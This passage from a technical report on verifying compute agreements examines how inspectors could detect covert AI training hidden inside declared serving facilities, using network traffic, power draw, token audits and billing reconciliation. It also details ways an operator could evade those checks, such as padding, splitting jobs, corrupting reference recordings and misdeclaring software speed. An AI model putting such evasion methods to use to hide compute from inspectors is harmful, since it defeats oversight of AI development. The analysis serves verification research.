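An inspector can learn more by changing the load. Suppose the reference unit moves 31 GB/s of cached context while it reads 442,000 prompt tokens a second. If the inspector sends test prompts that add 14,000 tokens a second, about 3 percent, traffic should rise by about 1 GB/s. Normal variation might hide such a small change, so the inspector would add the prompts in some ten-minute periods, chosen at random, and compare those periods with the rest. If traffic normally varies from period to period with a standard deviation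 *s*, the uncertainty in the difference is

standard error = *s* × √(2/*n*)

where *n* is the number of periods of each kind. With *s* = 5 GB/s and *n* = 200, the standard error is 0.5 GB/s, half the expected change. The test would take less than three days. It assumes that the periods vary independently and that the operator can't recognize the test prompts.

An operator could pass this test by adding dummy data whenever more prompts arrive, so a rise in traffic is weak evidence of honesty. Reducing the load is a better test because padding can only add traffic. The inspector could ask the operator to send a unit's users elsewhere, wait for their sessions to finish, and watch the links. Cached-context traffic should fall from 31 GB/s to almost nothing. If a hidden job were using 20 GB/s, that traffic would remain unless the operator stopped the job.

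Such a test would cost an honest operator up to about $4,200 an hour in lost revenue per unit, based on the earlier figure of $100,000 a day, and much less if other units had spare capacity to serve the users. Nobody appears to have published a trial of either load test on a working cluster.

Emptying a unit could also help an inspector detect low-communication training. At 4 bits per weight, the DiLoCo example for the reference unit averages about 0.13 GB/s, which would be easy to miss on a busy link because it is less than half a percent of the cached-context traffic. On an empty unit it would be the largest flow left, provided the test lasted long enough to include a synchronization. The operator could still suspend the run during the test, so the inspector would have to test at unpredictable times and often enough for the interruptions to matter.

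## Deciding how far website-fingerprinting results apply

Website fingerprinting has no counterpart to emptying a unit or adding test prompts, because the eavesdropper can only listen. Cai and colleagues describe the usual web attacker as local and passive, with one tap and unable to add, drop or change packets. Like earlier researchers, they also assume that the attacker knows exactly when each page starts to load and that nothing else is using the connection. An inspector differs from this attacker on almost every point.

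| Assumption | Website fingerprinting | Data center inspection | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party that hides | A person using shared privacy software | An operator, perhaps a state, that controls both ends of every internal link | Operator |
| Party that watches | An eavesdropper with no authority | An inspector with agreed access | Inspector |
| Possible answers | Often 100 pages or more | Two: training or serving | Inspector |
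| Length of observation | Seconds or minutes per page | Weeks or months per run | Inspector |
| Passive or active | Passive | Able to vary the load or request a pause | Inspector |
| Links | Usually one | Many, if the taps cover them | Inspector |
| Knowledge of the disguise | Published software that the attacker can run | Possibly secret and unique to one site | Operator |
| Tolerance for delay and cost | Low | High | Operator |

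### Advantages for the inspector

An inspector has to choose between only two answers, training or serving, and *The One-Page Setting* (2021) argues that tests with many possible pages make defenses look too strong. Its experiment used the same attack on the same recordings twice, first looking for any of 100 pages and then for one page at a time. Against the padding scheme FRONT, the share of visits detected rose from 18.5 to 92.9 percent. Against Tamaraw, the constant-rate scheme that had resisted earlier attacks, it rose from 2.9 to 91 percent.

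The attack on Tamaraw also wrongly flagged 21 percent of other visits. When the researchers held false alarms at the original 4.4 percent, the attack still detected 37 percent. Tamaraw hides everything except a rounded total length, but repeated visits to one page have similar lengths, so they round to the same few values. The lengths of other pages vary about three times as much. Ordinary training is at least as repetitive as visits to one page, because its gradient has a fixed size.

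Long observation can make even a poor detector useful. *The One-Page Setting* considers a detector that catches 90 percent of visits to a forbidden page and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. Over 1,000 page loads, an innocent person would set it off about 200 times, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 12.6

Someone who visited the forbidden page 100 times would set off the detector about 270 times, more than five standard deviations above the average for innocent people. The detector could flag 97 percent of such visitors and only 0.1 percent of innocent people.

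That calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for a data center. If an honest service resembles training in one hour, it will probably do so in the next. Disguised training can also escape detection repeatedly for the same reason. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* shows this effect in simulated power readings. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and hid 73 percent of five-minute recordings. By combining the recordings of each run, the detector caught 44 percent of disguised runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. But 25 of the 200 runs produced so little evidence that this method would never have caught them, however long the recording. With this disguise, a small model needed 93 percent more computing to learn as much.

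The inspector also has less trouble than a website-fingerprinting attacker in deciding where an observation starts and ends. Cui and colleagues point out that measuring a page's size requires finding its boundaries in continuous traffic, which is hard when people load several pages at once. An inspector can instead count bytes over a calendar month.

Finally, an inspector can demand declarations and check them, whereas an eavesdropper cannot ask a suspect for a list of visited pages or test it. Baker and colleagues propose checking declarations by re-running a random sample of the declared work, whether serving or training.

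### Advantages for the operator

A web browser has to download the page the server sends, but an operator writes the software on both sides of its internal links. It can therefore redesign the work to need less traffic, as low-communication training does. It can also spend far more than a privacy network run by volunteers. Delay is a smaller obstacle too, because a government might accept a training run that takes several months longer, while a web user may give up after a few seconds. The exchanges within ordinary training are still sensitive to delay, so the operator has more freedom over the length of the run than over the timing of each packet.

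A secret disguise also leaves the inspector without examples to learn from. In Rahman and Tajdari's chip-telemetry tests, a detector trained only on undisguised work recognized 6 to 96 percent of the first disguises, depending on the disguise. After training on examples, it recognized them all. When the researchers later let the evader examine the detector, the evader's new disguises hid AI training up to 94 percent of the time until the researchers retrained the detector. An inspector therefore has good reason to keep the exact detection rules secret.

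The operator can also divide its work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the number of chips in a job will reveal training between states, because the operator is effectively a single customer and can split a large job into innocent-looking pieces. Spreading helped in a simulation in *The One-Page Setting*, which kept the total number of forbidden visits among 1,000 people fixed. When 20 people made all the visits, the attack picked out more than 98 percent of those people, compared with 35 percent when 100 people shared the visits. But if the operator spreads one training run over several buildings, the run's gradients have to cross the edge taps.

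### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 facilities, and two of them train in secret. A detector catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest facilities. The share of alarms that are real is

(2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 998 × 0.01) = 1.8 / 11.78 ≈ 15%

About 17 of every 20 alarms would therefore flag honest operators, even though the detector classifies 99 percent of facilities correctly. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare violations are.

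| Violators among 1,000 facilities | Real alarms, 1% false-alarm rate | Real alarms, 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 47% |
| 2 | 15% | 64% |
| 10 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% |

High accuracy in an experiment can hide this problem. Rahman and Tajdari's detector was right 97 percent of the time when it classified work as training, but training made up more than 60 percent of their runs. The detector missed 1.1 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. With the same error rates and two violators among 1,000 facilities, only 6 percent of alarms would be correct.

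Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) demonstrated the base-rate fallacy on the web in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*. Their classifier, built to detect visits to four popular pages among some 35,000, caught 80 percent of those visits and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of others. If people were equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, only 0.4 percent of its alarms would be correct. The share rose to 53 percent when the researchers used the actual popularity of the four home pages, which accounted for 3.5 percent of visits in their records.

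Repeated testing adds false alarms. If the inspector ran the 1 percent test every month and the errors were independent, about 11 percent of honest facilities would trigger at least one false alarm within a year. Testing every five-minute recording would produce almost three false alarms per facility per day. The inspector therefore has to set the error rate for the whole period of observation, as the power study did for each run.

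A second test can help a great deal if its errors have different causes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. On average, 1.62 violators and 0.1 honest facilities would fail both tests, so 94 percent of the facilities that failed both would be violators. Repeating the first test would help much less, because some errors would recur. For example, an honest service that moves a lot of cached context would fail a test of interconnect volume every time.

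False alarms are also easier for an inspector to handle than for an eavesdropper on the web. The inspector in the example has about 12 alarms to investigate and can ask each operator for an explanation or a load test. At the same false-alarm rate, an eavesdropper who watched a million page loads would have about 10,000 false alarms and could not ask anyone about them.

### From closed-world to open-world results

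Cai and colleagues offer a way to estimate how a classifier would perform in an open world from its results in a closed one. Suppose it knows *n* sites and names the right one with probability *R*. The attacker cares about one of them, which receives a share *p* of all visits. The other known sites receive a share *q*, and sites the classifier has never seen receive the rest, *u*. If the classifier spreads its mistakes evenly, it wrongly names the target in 1/*n* of its mistakes on known sites and 1/*n* of visits to unknown ones. In simplified form,

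share of alarms that are real = *pR* / [*pR* + *q*(1 − *R*)/*n* + *u*/*n*]

For example, take a classifier that knows 100 sites and is right 95 percent of the time. The target receives 0.1 percent of visits, the other known sites 30 percent, and unknown sites 69.9 percent:

0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00015 + 0.00699) ≈ 12%

Almost all the false alarms come from unknown sites, so even 100 percent accuracy on known sites would raise the share of alarms that are real only from about 11.7 to 12.5 percent.

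In a data center, the counterpart of an unknown site is an honest service unlike any the inspector has recorded. The formula is probably too optimistic for such services, because the detector's errors would not be spread evenly across them. For example, a cluster that only reads long prompts can send about as much data as a training run, so a detector built without examples of such clusters would be quite likely to misclassify one as training. Recording more kinds of honest service may therefore reduce false alarms more than refining the detector on familiar ones.

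*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* lists honest workloads that might set off its detector, including servers that only read prompts and large batches of automated requests. One proposed remedy comes from physicists who search for gravitational waves, who keep a catalog of known interference from their instruments and discard signals that match it. An inspector could keep a similar list for each facility, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match an entry.

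### How well attacks survive realistic conditions

Juarez and colleagues also tested how much web attacks depend on laboratory conditions. Their main classifier was right about 77 percent of the time when people loaded one page at a time, but less than 10 percent of the time when a second page loaded in the background. Training in Belgium and testing in New York reduced accuracy from 67 to 9 percent. When a classifier trained on one version of the Tor browser was tested on an older version, its accuracy fell from 80 to 7 percent. Even with everything else fixed, accuracy dropped below 50 percent in under ten days because the pages changed.

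Attacks have improved since then, but the problem remains. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, tested 11 attacks under six kinds of realistic difficulty, and none did well on all of them. Shen's Robust Fingerprinting, which counts packets in short time slots, shows both the strength and the weakness of coarse measurements:

| Condition | Robust Fingerprinting | Best of the 11 attacks |
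|---|---|---|
| Mixture of three padding schemes | 96% accuracy | 96% |
| Sites recorded up to 16 months after training | 69% accuracy | 69% |
| After 16 months, with ten new examples per site | 70% accuracy | 70% |
| Two to five pages loading at once | 3% precision | 64% |

It did best against padding, aging data and a shortage of examples, all of which an inspector is likely to face. But it failed almost completely when several pages loaded together, a task it was not designed for. A data center link can carry several jobs at once, so the link's total traffic might hide a training run among them. The inspector can reduce this problem by recording which machines sent and received the data.

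In an open-world test on genuine Tor traffic, Deng and colleagues found that the best attack had a precision of only 50 percent, even with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant visits. Shadbeh and colleagues reached 95.6 percent with ten irrelevant visits for every relevant one. They attribute the poor results of an earlier real-world study partly to its training data, which was recorded where traffic leaves Tor and identified only the site, not the exact page. Shadbeh's attacker could train on exact pages and, from a Tor relay, could separate pages that load at the same time. An inspector who has taps on each unit and can ask the operator to run known workloads would have similar advantages.

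Their result still depends on the base rate. The published figures imply that the attack wrongly flagged about 0.4 percent of irrelevant visits. With 1,000 irrelevant visits for every relevant one, precision would fall from 95.6 percent to about 18 percent.

### Findings that carry over

The finding most likely to apply to AI training is that totals, durations and counts over time remain informative after padding. The web evidence covers many defenses and both old and new classifiers, and ordinary training, unlike low-communication training, has to exchange too much data for padding to hide.

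Low-overhead padding has a poor record against web attackers and should do poorly against an inspector for the same reason, although an inspector cannot study a secret disguise the way web attackers study a published defense. Constant-rate schemes are more of a concern for the inspector, because an operator could more easily tolerate the bandwidth and delay they add.

Published website-fingerprinting accuracies depend on which pages the researchers chose, how many they chose, and how closely the test traffic matched the traffic used to train the classifier. An accuracy of 95 percent on 100 websites, for example, therefore can't be used to estimate how often an inspector would recognize AI training.

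The overhead percentages are no more useful, because an operator would care instead about lost training time and the cost of imitating users. The mathematical minimum for padding also doesn't apply to an operator that compresses its gradients or synchronizes less often.

### An experiment to replace the analogy

A direct test would need at least two groups of servers, each large enough to hold a complete copy of the model, and network taps that the team running the servers cannot alter. That team would run both honest services and hidden training. A second team would see only the traffic and the first team's declarations, and would decide which traffic came from training.

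The honest services should include difficult cases, such as long-prompt reading, AI agents and image generation. The training should include ordinary runs and low-communication runs, with and without padding. Each disguise should have a fixed budget, such as making the run take 25, 50 or 100 percent longer, because someone willing to slow an activity down enough can hide almost anything. The disguises and the detector should be improved in turn, and the final scores should come from disguises the detector has not seen, as in Rahman and Tajdari's tests.

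Measuring false alarms would take the most work. If a detector examines *n* independent honest cases without a single false alarm, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate is below *f* only if

(1 − *f*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 1 percent, *n* has to be about 300, and for 0.1 percent, about 3,000. Thousands of five-minute recordings of one service would not be enough, because they are not independent. The team would need many different services, or records from many facilities, each observed for weeks to cover changes in demand and model updates.

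The most useful result would be a curve showing how much training speed an operator can keep while avoiding detection, at a false-alarm rate low enough for a real agreement. The experiment should also repeat the measurement with load tests and requested pauses, which no web study has tried. If a disguised run still avoided detection and kept most of its speed under those conditions, an inspector could not rely on traffic patterns to detect training.

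## Checking traffic against power, token counts and billing

A working service leaves records besides its traffic. Every answer uses chip time and electricity and, if the customer pays, brings in money. An operator that sends dummy data changes the byte count but nothing else. If it has its model answer invented questions instead, it generates tokens and uses chip time and power, but no customer pays for them. An inspector who compares several records can find a disguise that looks right in any one of them.

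This is a form of compute accounting. The inspector checks a sample of the operator's declared work, adds up the computing it needed, and compares the total with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too little computing is left over for a violation. This is difficult, according to Baker and colleagues, because no simple measurement gives a chip's rate of computation. Chips can run at anything from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of their peak speed.

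### One day at the reference unit

At DeepSeek's published speeds, the 32 servers of the reference unit generate 385,000 tokens a second:

385,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 33.3 billion tokens a day

The unit sends 8.3 TB to users at 250 bytes per token. It earns about $66,500 at the $2 per million tokens that Cankaya assumes. (The earlier figure of $100,000 a day is based on 50 billion tokens.) The unit also reads about 38 billion prompt tokens, which would add roughly $12,200 at DeepSeek's published prices and cache rate.

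For electricity, *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements of an H100 that draws about 300 W when it handles one request and 600 W when it handles 128 at once. A fully busy unit would therefore use

256 × 0.6 kW × 24 hours ≈ 3,690 kWh

or about 0.4 joules per output token. This covers only the GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts a facility with 10,000 such chips at about 10 MW, which would make the unit's share 6,144 kWh a day. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* cautions against comparing the two kinds of figure, because they differ by the facility's overhead. The inspector should therefore measure at the same point every time.

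### The same day with half the chips diverted

Suppose the operator trains on 128 of the chips and serves users on the rest. It can declare that all the chips were serving users and replace the missing traffic with dummy data, or it can declare that half the unit was idle. The table compares what the inspector would record in the first case and under honest operation.

| Record for one day | Honest, fully busy | Half training, with padding | Honest, half idle |
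|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine output tokens | 33.3 billion | 16.6 billion | 16.6 billion |
| External traffic | 8.3 TB | 8.3 TB, half of it dummy data | 4.2 TB |
| Active chip-hours | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| GPU electricity | 3,690 kWh | 3,690–3,990 kWh | About 2,760 kWh |
| Revenue | $66,500 | $33,300 | $33,300 |

If the operator declares a full service, its traffic and power use look right, but half the expected tokens and revenue are missing. If it declares half the unit idle and sends no dummy data, the tokens, traffic and revenue all agree, but the unit uses at least a third more electricity than a half-idle unit should.

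That excess is at least 920 kWh. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives an error of about 5 percent for power readings from the sensors built into Nvidia chips. That is 138 kWh here, so the excess is more than six times the likely error. The excess would be larger if the idle chips drew less than 300 W, as they probably would with no requests.

Electricity is much less useful for telling training from serving. The upper figure of 3,990 kWh assumes that the training chips run at their rated maximum of about 700 W. Even then, the unit uses only 8 percent more electricity than a busy unit that only serves users, which is not far outside the error of the readings.

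### What a power meter can't rule out

These comparisons assume that each job draws its usual amount of power, but an operator can change how much it draws. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power meter would miss if the operator did this to hide as much work as possible. On an Nvidia A100, the number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the values of the numbers being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two.

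If the operator does its declared work cheaply, it can spend the energy it saves on hidden work without raising the total. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. As a share of the chip's capacity, it can therefore be no more than the smaller of

*h* × (*r*max − *r*min) / *r*hidden + *b*

and

(1 − *h*) × *γ*

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and *r*hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and *γ* is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's.

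Suppose a chip is half occupied by declared work in a 16-bit format, and the hidden work uses the same format, as training probably would. With the A100 measurements, the first limit is

0.5 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.76 + 0.17 ≈ 0.89

and the second is 0.5. The meter therefore can't exclude the possibility that hidden work fills the entire free half of the chip.

In the worst case, an operator running hidden work in faster 8-bit arithmetic could hide up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity for 16-bit work. This probably overstates the problem, because it assumes the operator can get every favorable condition at once. In a real test with matched energy totals, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to at most 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

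The bound falls if the inspector knows more. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34, assuming the inspector's chips behave almost exactly like the operator's. In the half-occupied example, the bound falls from 0.5 to about 0.21. If the inspector can also assume that the hidden work resembles two particular language-model workloads and that the chip never sits cold, the worst case is 0.059. But re-running helps little unless the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of verifying that speed is ready for use.

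All these figures come from single A100s. Kimpson and colleagues have no equivalent bound for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to divide the work among chips.

### Comparing the current with a recording of declared work

Total energy doesn't show how power use varies over time, which can help show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used that variation to check an operator's declared workload of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A detector learned the patterns of those three activities and flagged anything else. Unlike the classifiers described earlier, it needed no examples of AI training.

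Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The methods used to disguise training included alternating it with serving, running both at once, varying the timing of training steps, padding, and limiting the chip's power. A detector using the current readings flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained disguised training.

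Kimpson also tested the detector as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Most of those 8.8 hours were idle, and less than half an hour was serving. The monitor raised no false alarms during serving, but a test that short cannot statistically rule out a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. With a probe on each of the reference unit's 256 chips, that rate would mean about 1,600 false alarms an hour, so the method needs much longer tests on honest services.

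The method also depends on the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference altogether, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the idle period, so an inspector would have noticed the problem. When idle time was used to set the alarm threshold but left out of the data used to train the detector on normal work, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. This mistake was harder to notice because the monitor raised no false alarms.

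Training during the reference recording could also keep the monitor from detecting disguised training without anyone noticing. Adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of threshold recordings hid one of the disguised runs completely. An inspector therefore has to witness the recording and make sure the operator cannot train during it. Testing the monitor later with known training can reveal a corrupted threshold, but not always. In this case, the monitor still recognized more than 99 percent of ordinary training while missing the disguised run.

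In the tests, the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector, though a government probably would. The tests also left out the scattered LoRA updates that had caused the most trouble in earlier power studies, and they used a very small model on a single chip. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. Permissible non-AI work triggered the monitor almost continuously, so the inspector would still have to ask what had happened.

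For the reference unit, such a monitor could address the main weakness of the electricity total, which is that it hardly changes when half the chips switch from serving to training. It would also limit an operator's use of operations that take unusually little energy, because they might not look like the recorded service.

### Auditing tokens that users never receive

Token counts link the other records, but the inspector can't always get them from traffic. Reasoning models generate a long working text before they answer, and most large providers charge for that text without returning it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 2,624 hidden tokens. If the visible answer had 300 tokens, the user would receive about a tenth of what the model generated. At that ratio, an honest reference unit would send 0.85 TB a day instead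 of 8.3 TB.

An operator could exploit this without sending any dummy data by serving users on half the chips and claiming that the other half generated 16.6 billion hidden tokens. The low traffic would be consistent with that claim.

Researchers have studied the same problem as a form of overcharging. Customers want to know whether a provider has exaggerated the number of hidden tokens on their bill, and an inspector wants to know whether an operator has exaggerated it to account for chip time. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two kinds of exaggeration: extra tokens, and extra calls to models or tools by an AI agent. It proposes that auditors check whether the number of hidden tokens is reasonable and whether those tokens contributed to the answer.

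One way to check the number of hidden tokens is to predict it from the prompt and the visible answer. *CoIn* (2025) describes another, in which the provider commits cryptographically to its hidden tokens so that an auditor can check the count and test whether samples of them are relevant to the answer. But *Token Inflation* (2026) found that dishonest providers could defeat three recent auditing methods because the providers controlled the evidence, and concluded that token counts must be tied to independent evidence of computation.

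An inspector can get more of that evidence than a customer can. The operator could store the full reasoning text and give the inspector a hash of it when the answer leaves the building. The inspector could then rerun randomly chosen requests on the declared model and check the hidden text as well as the visible answer. As with dummy answers, a few checks would probably expose an operator that invented half its tokens. But a successful check would show only that the declared model generated the tokens, not that a real customer had requested them.

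### Honest reasons for a mismatch

Even if nobody cheats, the records can disagree by more than the factor of two in the example. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) says that "the same AI cluster may deliver very different levels of output" depending on its configuration and use.

| Honest reason | Effect on the records | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | Power falls less than output | Nearly idle H100s draw about half their busy power |
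| Cached prompts | Less chip time and revenue per prompt token | 56% of DeepSeek's input |
| Hidden reasoning | Chip time and billed tokens without external traffic | 2,624 hidden tokens in one response |
| Faster answers for each user | Fewer tokens per chip | Up to 30-fold |
| Free users | Tokens without revenue | All of DeepSeek's web and app use |
| Internal use | Chip time without revenue, and sometimes without external traffic | No published figure found |
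| Discounts | Less revenue per token | Cached input costs a quarter of the normal price |
| Better software | More tokens per chip | 51% between two DeepSeek systems |
| Newer chips | Less energy per token | 16–39% from H100 to H200 |

Revenue is the least reliable figure. Analytics Vidhya gives DeepSeek's theoretical revenue for one day as $562,027, which assumes that every token was billed at the price of its R1 model. DeepSeek called its actual revenue "substantially lower," according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, partly because it doesn't charge for all its services. It also sold its V3 model for less and gave discounts at night.

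At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek used to estimate its costs, renting the reference unit would cost about $12,300 a day. That is less than a fifth of the unit's theoretical revenue, so a service that collects only half of that revenue might still be a good business.

The amount of internal use is hard to estimate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* includes a background of small training and fine-tuning jobs in its simulations, and a limit on large runs might well permit such jobs. DeepSeek's nightly research and training is another example of internal use. An agreement that allows such work should require the operator to declare it separately, along with the chips and hours set aside for it.

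Caching can change the chip time needed for prompts even more than DeepSeek's figures suggest. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a test based on real coding-agent sessions in which a median of 99.2 percent of the prompt could in theory come from the cache. The Decoder reports 56.3 percent for DeepSeek, so the coding-agent test would leave about one fifty-fifth as much new text to process for the same number of prompt tokens. The inspector therefore needs separate counts of cached and new tokens.

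The largest difference in output per chip comes from how quickly the service answers each user. In one configuration SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. An operator could therefore say that it serves users at high speed to explain why its chips produce so little. But the edge tap should then show tokens arriving about 4 milliseconds apart instead of 40, if the service streams them individually.

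Power draw is a second check on that explanation, because chips that handle few requests at once usually draw less power. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a server with eight H100s on one request at a time. The server drew 1.7 to 1.9 kW with mixture-of-experts models and 3.2 kW with a conventional 70-billion-weight model, and its energy use per token was on average 6.6 times as high as under a normal load. If an operator says a unit handles few requests at once but the unit draws as much power as a fully loaded one, the operator needs another explanation.

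Better software creates a less obvious hiding place. If an operator quietly adopted the serving system that LMSYS tested, which is 51 percent faster than DeepSeek's, but declared the slower speed, it could produce the full 385,000 tokens a second with

385,000 / 22,300 ≈ 17.3 servers

instead of 26. With 18 servers generating answers, it could divert the other 8, a quarter of the unit, while its tokens, traffic and revenue all stayed correct.

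The inspector can reduce this risk by measuring the speed of the operator's own software on the actual chips and repeating the measurement after every update, because old figures can quickly become useless. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report a 100-fold improvement in performance within 26 days in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. Hardware changes matter less. In tests of small Llama models, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that an H200 used 61 to 84 percent as much energy per token as an H100.

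The inspector's own assumptions can also make an honest operator look guilty. One of Baker and colleagues' methods converts declared work into chip time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

Training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, and serving it takes about a third of that. If 56.3 percent of prompt tokens come from the cache, the reference unit has to process about 50 billion tokens a day, including those it generates. At the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier for training, this work would account for only about 2,900 of the unit's 6,144 chip-hours. More than half the chip-hours would seem unaccounted for, even though every chip was serving users at the speed DeepSeek reports.

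Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed efficiency on what operators achieve in practice and helping less efficient operators reach it. They also point out that operators could hide work if they had too much choice in how to assign jobs. Suppose one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could claim that each server did its slower job when each actually did its faster one, which would hide half the work. The inspector could prevent this by requiring the operator to assign jobs efficiently.

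### The order of reconciliation

The inspector should start with the records it can measure itself and leave those that depend most on outside parties until last:

1. Fix the list of chips and the period, so that every record covers the same machines and hours.
2. Use power readings from each server to estimate how many chip-hours were active.
3. Check a random sample of declared requests, including hidden tokens, and use measured speeds to calculate how many chip-hours the declared tokens explain.
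4. Multiply the tokens that users received by the average bytes per token, add any other declared traffic, and compare the result with the edge tap. The remainder may be padding.
5. Compare billed tokens with payments, after separating free, discounted and internal use.

A month is a better period than a day for the final comparison, because payments arrive later than the work and discounts vary. Power and tokens are worth comparing every hour, because an operator that trains only at night might otherwise offset the mismatch between them with efficient serving during the day.

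| Record | Who could certify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips present | The inspector, by counting and sealing them | Undeclared chips elsewhere |
| Electricity | The inspector, with sealed meters; the power company as a second source | Hidden cables and private generators |
| External traffic | The inspector, with network taps | Cables without taps |
| Tokens | A computing cluster both sides trust, by replaying samples | Requests from invented users |
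| Revenue | Banks, payment companies and independent auditors | Government influence and payments from front companies |

Baker and colleagues propose electricity meters on the power supply to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would read the meters on site under the operator's supervision, much as nuclear inspectors do. They could also compare the readings with the building's cooling equipment and heat output.

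The power company's records are weaker evidence, because the inspector needs the company's cooperation and an operator can generate its own electricity, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out. Rahman and Tajdari checked the chips' own power readings against an external meter for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. An inspector could do the same for a sample of servers.

Even a small share of unexplained computing can matter at a large site. In a facility with 200,000 chips, 1 percent is 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. No published method can account for a facility's computing that precisely. Keeping a separate ledger for each unit would help. If the operator put those 2,000 chips together, they would fill about eight reference units, whose records would be completely wrong. If the operator spread them evenly over all 781 units, each would have only two or three, too few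 to hold a copy of a large model. Training would then have to send large amounts of data between units, where network taps could detect it.

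## Confirming that requests come from outside users

Chip time, electricity use, token counts and reruns of sampled answers can all look right even if the operator sent every request itself. This would matter little if the requests only wasted chips, but they could also serve to train a model, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether reinforcement learning could bypass their traffic limits and still make a model much more capable.

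### How reinforcement learning resembles serving

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the method as a loop:

1. A controller picks a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems.
2. The current model generates several answers to each task. Engineers call these rollouts.
3. A checker scores the answers, for example by running the code they contain.
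4. The trainer adjusts the weights to favor the better answers, and sends the new weights to the machines that generate the next batch.

One common version compares each answer with the others for the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight answers score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

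The second step runs on the same software as ordinary serving and often takes most of the time. Gholipour and colleagues measured it at 49 percent of each round, or 58 percent with longer answers, and cite other measurements of about 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 percent for a code model and 91 percent for a mathematics model, rising above 95 percent when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more.

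Reinforcement learning was a small part of training until recently. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares it with pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text:

| Model | Released | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam | October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 170% |
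| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 400% |

Lambert also reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. In that estimate, post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5 percent of their computing in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67 to 7 percent. The later quarters are projections.

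GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because chips are less efficient when they generate answers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, Beam's reinforcement learning would have needed about 0.85 times as many operations as its pretraining, although it took 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. GPU-hours are still the more useful measure for an inspector who has to account for chips.

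An operator that ran the whole training loop inside a declared serving facility would still leave traces. Each update changes the weights, so every copy of the model has to receive new ones. If a model with 671 billion weights were updated every ten minutes, each copy would receive 1.34 TB per update, an average of 2.2 GB/s. A service that only answers users rarely reloads its model. The updated model's answers would also fail to match those of the declared model. The operator could reduce the weight transfers by updating less often or training only a small set of added weights, but this would impair learning somewhat.

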